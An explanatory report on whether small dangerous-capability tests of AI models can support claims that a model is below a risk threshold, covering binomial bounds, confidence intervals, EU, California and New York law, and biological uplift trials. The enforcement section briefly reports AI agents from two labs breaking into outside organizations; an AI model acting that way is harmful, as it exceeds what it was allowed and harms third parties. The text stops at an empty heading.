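# Statistical power of dangerous capability tests as evidence of inadequate assessment

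## What a clean test result can show

Dangerous capability tests check whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. Developers compare the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which their own policy or the law requires stronger safeguards. Often a test ends without a single success, and the developer reports that the model did not reach the threshold.

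A developer's report of a clean test result may be sound, or it may rest on a test so small that a model at the capability threshold would probably have passed too. The European Union, California and New York now have laws on how developers assess such risks, so the difference could matter in court. The question is whether the size of a test alone could show that the developer had no adequate basis for the report, even if nobody later discovers the capability.

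A null result is a test outcome that shows no success, or no statistically significant difference between two groups. It is a false negative if the capability was there and the test missed it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real, so a test with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test with a given sample size would find with a stated probability. *Capable but Careless* (2026) studied whether AI agents that operate computers leak private information. At 80% power, its minimum detectable difference in leakage was 11.7 percentage points with a sample of 117 and 17.2 points with a sample of 50.

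In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges, Kaye and Stern (2025) call a null result from a low-power study "inconclusive rather than negative". They also say, and developers will want to quote this, that when a study had a good chance of detecting a meaningful effect and found nothing, the result can be persuasive evidence of little or no effect.

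A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. When only high values are worrying, the relevant figure is the upper bound, the highest true rate that the results do not exclude at that confidence level. The 95% describes the method and is not the probability that the true value lies inside a particular interval, though Kaye and Stern cite opinions in which courts read it that way.

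### The bound for zero successes

Suppose a model at the threshold has probability p of succeeding in each attempt, where an attempt is one run of the model on one task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n.

If the threshold is a 10% success rate per attempt and the test has 20 attempts, a model exactly at the threshold produces a clean result with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

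The upper bound is the highest true rate p at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time. Setting the same formula, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 13.9% for 20 attempts. Twenty clean attempts therefore exclude true rates above about 14%, but not a rate of 10%. To exclude 10%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9, which is 28.4, so the developer needs 29 clean attempts.

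The upper bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how people who monitor drug safety use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule overstates the bound in very small tests and is close to exact from about 30 attempts.

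| Attempts, all clean | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 12% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.0% | 3% |

Whether an upper limit is low enough depends on the maximum rate considered tolerable. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports zero false admissions among 20 components, with an upper limit of 13.9%. The researchers had fixed a tolerance of 20% in advance, so by their own standard they were right to declare safety confirmed. If the tolerance had been 10%, the same 20 results would not have been enough.

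If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a test of 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. That exceeds the conventional target of 80% power, which 16 attempts would meet, so the developer could fairly call the test adequately powered. A critic could fairly reply that 20 attempts without a success do not exclude the 10% threshold at 95% confidence, which would take 29. A test of five attempts is much harder to defend, because a model at the threshold would have a 59% chance of recording no successes.

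*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out, for early clinical trials, that the exact formula works at any confidence level, so the level is a choice. Ruling out a 10% rate takes 22 clean attempts at 90% confidence and 44 at 99%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases the standard on the stakes instead. On this approach, a clean result shifts the odds from a worrying rate toward an acceptable one, and the required shift grows with the harm of a wrong release. Twenty clean attempts shift the odds from a 10% rate toward a 5% rate by a factor of about three, so even a small test provides some evidence. If a wrong release would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the developer would need a factor of 100, which takes 86 clean attempts.

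The weakest part of the calculation is p, because developers do not generally write thresholds as success rates. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, among other routes, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The definition, as OpenAI restated it in September 2026, includes no frequency, so it is unclear whether a model that manages this once in 200 attempts meets the threshold. If it does, excluding the capability takes 598 clean attempts. A critic who says that a test was too small therefore has to supply a rate and defend it. If the rate is so low that every possible test fails, the standard is a poor way to single out one developer. Kaur calculates that excluding a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and argues that no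 test of feasible size can exclude sufficiently rare harms, so developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for them.

The p in the formula is also the model's success rate under the test's conditions, which may be lower than the rate a determined user would reach. Medical researchers have the same difficulty, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who meets a claim of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for events as well as how many patients they studied. For AI models, thoroughness is largely a matter of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. If weak elicitation halves the success rate of a model at the 10% threshold, all 20 attempts fail 36% of the time instead of 12%. Kaur proposes running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability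 and publishing how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report that rate.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard. If attempts are correlated, the true bound is weaker than the calculated one. The formula changes if a developer uses pass@k, which counts a task as solved when any one of k attempts succeeds.

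### Finding a capability and excluding it

A test can fail to find a capability without ruling it out. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold. The company had not yet found that Astra had reached it, but it tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. By September 10, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) was reporting that OpenAI now considered the threshold reached.

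In formal testing, choosing between the two questions means choosing a null hypothesis, the assumption that an analyst keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. "Very unlikely" usually means a chance below 5%, a figure that Kaye and Stern call a convention.

Suppose the analyst assumes that the model's true success rate is at or below 10% and looks for evidence that it is higher. With 20 attempts, rejecting that assumption requires five successes. Four are not enough, because a model with a 10% rate would score four or more in 13% of such tests. A model with a true rate of 20%, twice the threshold, would score five or more in only 37% of them. With five attempts, rejection requires three successes, which the same model would reach only 6% of the time. Under this null hypothesis, smaller tests favor the developer because they are less likely to detect a rate above the threshold.

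The analyst could instead assume that the rate is 10% or higher and require the developer to show otherwise. With 20 attempts, even zero successes would not be enough. With 29, zero successes would be enough, but a model with a true rate of 2% would succeed at least once 44% of the time. With 46, the developer could still exclude a 10% rate after one success, and the 2% model would pass 77% of the time instead of 56%. Under this assumption a small sample hurts the developer, who therefore has a reason to fund a larger test.

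A developer who concludes from zero successes in five attempts that the model is below the threshold has assumed that the model is safe, failed to disprove it, and then reported the result as if it ruled out a capability above the threshold.

At least one developer has written the stricter default into its own policy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that stronger safeguards applied if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without having found that the model needed them. Its scientist Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

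This default becomes harder to maintain as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Later that month it replaced the policy, first published in 2023, with a comprehensive rewrite. The 2025 wording is therefore evidence of what a developer considered reasonable at the time, but not a reliable guide to Anthropic's current commitments.

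A critic would also be wrong to judge one kind of test by a power figure calculated for another. Comparing the harm rates of two models takes far more data than setting an upper bound on the rate of one. Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts exclude a harm rate of 1%, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. A set of 520 prompts is therefore more than large enough to set the 1% bound, even though it is far too small for the comparison.

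### Error bars in small tests

Developers who publish error bars may still understate the uncertainty. The usual method assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper on making evaluations more statistically rigorous, gives the standard error for a success rate s on n questions as √(s(1 − s)/n), with a 95% interval extending 1.96 standard errors to each side. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which concerns large samples, and it works well for tests with thousands of questions.

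The formula fails when there are no successes. Setting s = 0 makes the standard error zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if five failed attempts had proved that success was impossible. Kaye and Stern show the same problem with firearms examiners who made no false matches in 45 comparisons. They write that an interval of zero width "cannot be right", and error rates up to 6.5% remain compatible with that record.

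The normal approximation is unreliable even when a model succeeds once rather than never. For one success in 20 attempts, it gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of −4.6% to 14.6%, while an exact calculation gives 0.1% to 24.9%. A developer with a threshold of 20% could claim to have ruled it out using the first interval but not the second.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and counted how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

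The standard exact alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from binomial probabilities, as the bound for zero successes was. Bowyer and colleagues find it somewhat too wide and prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a simple Bayesian one. The choice hardly matters for a clean test: with zero successes in 20 attempts, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 16.8% and the Wilson interval at 16.1%. It matters more whether the analyst reports a two-sided interval or only an upper bound. Half of the two-sided interval's 5% error is assigned to the lower end, so it takes 36 clean attempts to bring the upper limit below 10%, compared with 29 for the one-sided bound. An expert who wants to call a test of 30 attempts inadequate will be tempted to use the two-sided figure, but the one-sided bound is the appropriate one because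 the only question is whether the rate is too high.

If the attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate after zero successes is valid for a test of any size. Both sides need this bound when they dispute whether a test of five attempts was too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics below 15 samples, which is a sensible precaution for general use but would leave out the bound in such a dispute.

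### Proof from the design of a test

Before running a test, a developer can calculate the best bound that a clean result could provide from the planned number of attempts, the success rate that would count as a crossing and the confidence level. Kaur's central practical point is that a laboratory can therefore know in advance what it will be entitled to claim. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly proposes a reporting format for AI evaluations in which evaluators would justify their sample sizes and report detectable effects. Calculating power after a test raises separate problems, but the bound from a planned number of attempts does not depend on the test's outcome.

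So a critic can use the test plan alone, without access to the model, to show that a test could not have ruled out a threshold crossing. For example, if a developer planned five attempts and the threshold corresponds to a 10% success rate, the upper bound on the model's success rate would be 45% even if all five failed.

The more familiar way to discredit a safety report is for someone to later get the model to do what the developer said it could not, but this is weaker evidence of a poor assessment than it looks. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail every attempt in a 29-attempt test 4.7% of the time, so a later success can follow a sound test. The success may also depend on elicitation methods that nobody had when the developer ran the test. Conversely, an inadequate test can give the right answer. If a model truly lacks the capability, five attempts will all fail and no later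 success will contradict the report, but five attempts are too few to show that the capability is absent.

The strength of an argument from test design depends on what the developer claimed. A report that the model failed all five attempts is true whatever the model can do. To claim that the model is below the threshold, the developer needs an upper bound on the model's success rate that is below the threshold, or other evidence. OpenAI's August decision on Astra drew on expert assessments as well as test results, and a developer with a small clean test may have similar evidence on file.

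## What the testing laws in Europe, California and New York require

None of the three laws specifies how many tasks, attempts or participants a dangerous capability test must have. The European Union regulates the quality of the test, so a critic there can argue directly that a test was too small. California and New York mainly regulate what a developer promises and reports, so a small test matters there mostly when the developer promised a better one or claimed more than the results support.

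### The European standard

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose effects could spread through the whole EU market. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Paragraph 1(b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not mention sample size.

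Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act lets a provider demonstrate compliance by relying on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonized technical standard. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The Act does not define "adequate" here, and Article 55 otherwise uses the word only for cybersecurity. The tests themselves must reflect the "state of the art".

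The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. The Code describes itself as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory can follow it and still infringe the Act.

Appendix 3.1 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines internal validity as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. The Code gives eleven examples of how a developer may show internal validity, and the first two are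 "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power".

A developer has a good textual argument that these examples are optional. The glossary introduces them with "may be shown by, e.g.", and notes that the demonstration will differ between risks and methods. Elsewhere, the glossary defines "including" as introducing a list that is the minimum required, but the drafters did not use that word for sample size. The Code also sets numbers elsewhere, but not for the size of a test. It calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and it requires the developer's report to the regulator to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

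The critic answers that only the examples are optional. The signatory commits to ensuring internal validity, and the definition rules out shortcomings that could undermine the results. If a developer concludes from five failed attempts that a model's success rate is below 10%, when the upper bound is 45%, the small number of attempts is such a shortcoming. Blind grading and clean test data, which are among the listed examples, would not fix it. Inspecting the attempts in detail might help, for instance if the model never got past the first step, but the developer would then be relying on what happened in the attempts rather than on the number of failures.

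The critic's reading is the better one, but it supports only a limited conclusion. "Large enough" has no meaning until someone states what the test was supposed to detect or exclude, and the Code leaves that to the developer. The second example also mentions only "measuring" statistical power and sets no minimum, so a developer that calculated and reported 30% power has done what it describes.

Current industry practice is a weak defense under this text. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and under the glossary the state of the art "goes beyond best practice", which is what providers generally accept. A developer therefore cannot defend itself just by saying that its competitors do not report power either, and the power calculation for a clean result is elementary. For an expensive kind of test, however, the state of the art may be a small test if nobody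 has managed to run a large one.

The Code's recitals allow a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A small test will rarely qualify for that exception on its own.

### Which tests the Code covers

A critic who says a test was too small first has to establish what it was for. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can include a set amount of training compute. These evaluations need not follow Appendix 3, so running only five attempts in a quick check halfway through training would not breach the appendix.

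Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before placing the model on the market. The signatory must complete a new one when something materially undermines the earlier justification and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. It need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". A developer might cite this wording to reuse a light test from the training period in the release decision. That would be a strained reading, because the Code demands rigor for that decision, but the text does not expressly forbid it.

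Measure 4.1 of the Code also requires "measurable" risk tiers defined by model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Together, these rules come close to requiring the developer to show that the model is below the threshold.

The tiers are compulsory for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A threshold with no success rate, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, is hard to call statistically measurable, but the Code does not define "measurable". Measure 3.4 also lets developers express their risk estimates qualitatively, for example as "moderate" or "critical". A developer could therefore combine a small test with expert judgment and reach a qualitative conclusion without committing to a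 rate.

### Re-runs, attackers and margins of error

Other provisions of the Code make a small sample harder to excuse. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and adequate staff and engineering support. The glossary does not define "adequate". But if internal messages showed that a team wanted 30 attempts and had compute for only five, a critic could rely on this appendix without arguing over what "large enough" means.

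Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, by adapting computing time, tools, prompts and further training. It does not list repeated attempts. A critic can argue that it should, because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked will keep trying. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, an attacker with 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, while a developer who tests five attempts has a 4.9% chance of seeing at least one.

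The number of attempts an attacker could make depends on the scenario, which the developer writes. The Code gives figures for an attacker's resources only in its security rules, which describe an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That description would be a sensible standard for a cyber test, but the Code does not apply it to tests.

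The Code has two separate provisions on safety margins. The one in Appendix 2.2 mentions "measurement errors", but it covers only a claim that a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an older reference model. If the claim holds, the developer is exempt from some duties, including the duty to bring in independent external evaluators. The new model qualifies only if its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", although the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

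The precision of this comparison depends on the number of questions. If two models each score 50% on a 100-question benchmark, and the scores are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±14 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about ±4.4 points. Comparing the models question by question can narrow these margins, but a developer would still struggle to call 14 points negligible.

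Measure 4.1 sets the general margin, which applies whenever a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, and the listed examples are under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Sampling error is not listed, but it is plainly a form of uncertainty. A small test with no extra margin is therefore hard to defend, but a small test could be lawful if the developer left a correspondingly wide gap between the result and the tier, or added safeguards as if the model had reached the tier.

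### Enforcement in Europe

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Gao (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines. Any person or company can also use the Office's complaint tool. A critic who has only a published test report could use the tool to submit a calculation of the report's upper bound.

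The Office itself can obtain much better evidence. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to report all relevant evaluation results to it, along with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and how they conducted each evaluation. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. Breaching the Code alone is not enough, but the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

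To fine a signatory for running too small a test, the Commission would first have to decide that the test lacked internal validity, which would prevent the signatory from relying on the Code, and that the signatory had no other adequate means of compliance. It would then have to find that the shortfall infringed Article 55 and was at least negligent. Negligence may be the easiest of these to show, because the signatory could have calculated the upper bound before running the test. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

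Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. If a developer tells the AI Office that its tests ruled out a capability when they did not, the Commission could pursue the developer for that answer without first deciding how large the test should have been.

So far the Commission has only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In October it emerged that the Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organizations over the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes these requests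 as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments.

Formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. As of December 6, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Nothing public in either matter concerns the number of samples in a test.

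The cases may still decide whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If it does not, a critic could not use Article 55 to challenge an undersized test of a model that its developer has not released, as was the case with OpenAI's Astra in August.

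Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, other civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter's signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. When a test records no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is easy to check, but it is harder to check how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

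### California: the developer's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. Its most extensive requirements apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The section leaves the thresholds and the tests to the developer.

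So the framework's wording determines what a small test can prove about compliance. Suppose a developer's framework promises to rule out a 10% success rate at 95% confidence before release, which takes 29 attempts with no successes. If the developer releases the model after only 20 attempts, it has not complied with its framework, whatever the model can do. If the framework promises only "appropriate evaluations", the same 20 attempts prove very little.

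Many disputes would fall between these two. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, required a determination that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Under a framework like that, a critic could argue that a test whose upper bound lies above the threshold cannot support the determination. The developer could reply that it also relied on other evidence, and the framework might not specify how much the determination had to depend on the test.

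This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise less, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. Those bodies will have little to verify about sample size unless California expects frameworks to include some statistics.

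### California: statements about risk

SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and any involvement of third-party evaluators in transparency reports for new models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Developers can do this in the model cards or system cards that many already publish. The summary mentions no duty to report the number of attempts, and without that number a reader cannot calculate what a clean result rules out.

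Under the California Legislature's text, no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. A developer that accurately reports five failed attempts does not violate this prohibition, but one that claims those attempts alone rule out a capability may be making a misleading statement. Courts have long judged claims about what tests prove, mostly in advertising cases.

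The statement must also concern a catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* reports that the law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A claim that a model gives little help to human hackers may therefore fall outside the prohibition, even if the test behind it was far too small.

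The prohibition does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Sincere belief alone is therefore not enough. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

A dispute about sample size would mostly concern reasonableness. The critic would argue that the developer could have calculated the upper bound in minutes. The developer would cite expert opinion, results on related tests and industry practice, which count for more under a reasonableness standard than under Europe's "state of the art" standard. If the developer's own statistician had warned that the test could not support the claim, the developer's good faith would also be in doubt.

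The exception covers only the subdivision on false and misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, so a developer that promised 29 attempts and ran 20 could use the exception to defend what it said about the test, but not to excuse the shortfall.

*California SB 53* (2025) has no general requirement that testing be adequate. The closest language is a legislative finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court might use this to help interpret an unclear provision, but the finding does not create a duty to run a test of any particular size.

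The state attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the committee analysis. No enforcement action appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the meaning of "reasonable under the circumstances" for an AI test is untested.

### New York's RAISE Act

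New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a critic could have used a weak test as evidence that the developer had no sound basis for considering the risk reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it toward California's approach.

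The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with the California and Illinois laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As amended, the act mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks and to avoid materially false or misleading statements. "Adequate" testing has no fixed statistical meaning, so, much as in California, a critic of a test's sample size must show that the test fell short of what the developer promised or could not support what the developer claimed.

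Under the terms Hochul announced at signing, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York could not yet enforce it in December 2026.

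## Trials of AI help with biological weapons tasks

Samples are smallest when the test subjects are people. A developer can run a model on a task hundreds of times, but to learn whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to study people as they work on tasks. Uplift trials measure how much a model's help improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the two groups' scores. The control group normally has the internet because, as Anthropic explains on its red team's website, testers need to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative".

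Participants in these trials write plans, answer questions or practice harmless laboratory skills. They never make a weapon, so even a very large trial measures performance on a stand-in for the real task.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose each participant either succeeds or fails, and the model raises the true success rate from 25% to 50%. With 10 people per group, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √((0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5)/10), or about 21 percentage points. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 41 points. The true difference is 25 points, so the trial detects it only about 22% of the time.

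For 80% power, the trial needs about 55 people per group, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.25². The 0.84 is the extra margin, in standard errors, that gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| People per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 25 | 47% |
| 55 | 80% |
| 75 | 91% |

These figures depend on the choice of test. A one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, needs about 44 people per group. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small groups, is stricter than the normal approximation. If two of ten people succeed without the model, eight of ten must succeed with it for the two-sided version to show a significant difference.

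Trials need many more participants when success is rare. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group. Graded scores contain more information than a pass or fail, so a trial that uses them can be smaller. With 10 people per group, such a trial has 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary).

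### OpenAI's 2024 study and its correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the first large trial, which is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, the trial compared 25 people who had GPT-4 and the internet with 25 who had only the internet. Graders scored the answers to five research tasks without knowing who had used GPT-4.

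On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and summarized the result as "at most a mild uplift". It also acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect "only very large effect sizes".

The dispute was over how OpenAI had defined significance. Testing many differences at the 5% level produces false alarms. With 50 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% cutoff by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five outcome measures, five tasks and two groups of people, or 50 combinations, and correcting for all of them would lower the cutoff to 0.1%. With 25 people on each side, an effect that an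 uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time would then be detected only about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the main public objection was to this correction.

The critics had a good point about incentives. A statistical correction that makes effects harder to detect restrains a drug company, which usually wants to find an effect. But the same correction makes an AI developer testing for danger more likely to find none, which is the result it would usually prefer. OpenAI itself noted that standard methods aim to minimize false positives, while false negatives may be far more harmful in this field.

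Whether the uncorrected result is valid depends on when total accuracy was chosen as the main measure. If an analyst chose it after seeing the data, the test no longer limits the false positive rate to 5%. If it was the main measure from the start, it needed little or no correction. A developer can avoid this dispute by registering one primary outcome before the trial.

Calling the difference significant would not have shown danger, because OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. It tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with GPT-4, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI published the increases and the footnote, so the correction hid nothing from a careful reader, but it allowed a summary that sounded more reassuring than the data were.

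### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported a smaller trial with a much larger effect. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The group with only internet access scored 25% ± 13%, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%.

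Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had also set numerical marks for uplift. It judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, below the lower mark, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out" the threshold, and it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

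On the most favorable plausible reading, the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe the spread among individual participants. With ten people per group, the one-sided 95% upper bound on Opus 4's uplift is then about 3.4 times. If the figures are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the group average, the bound is above 6 times. Both bounds exceed the 2.8 threshold, so a developer who compared only the measured uplift of 2.53 with that threshold would have declared the model below it on evidence that could not establish this.

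Sonnet 4 is harder to judge. Its uplift was 1.70 times, and Anthropic concluded that it did not meet the threshold. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the upper bound is about 2.3 times and the trial supports that conclusion on its own. If they are standard errors, the bound is above 4 times and the conclusion needs other evidence. Anthropic also had expert testing and automated results that supported the same conclusion, though it noted that the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. A critic of the conclusion therefore has to establish what "±" means before arguing that ten people were too few.

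### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

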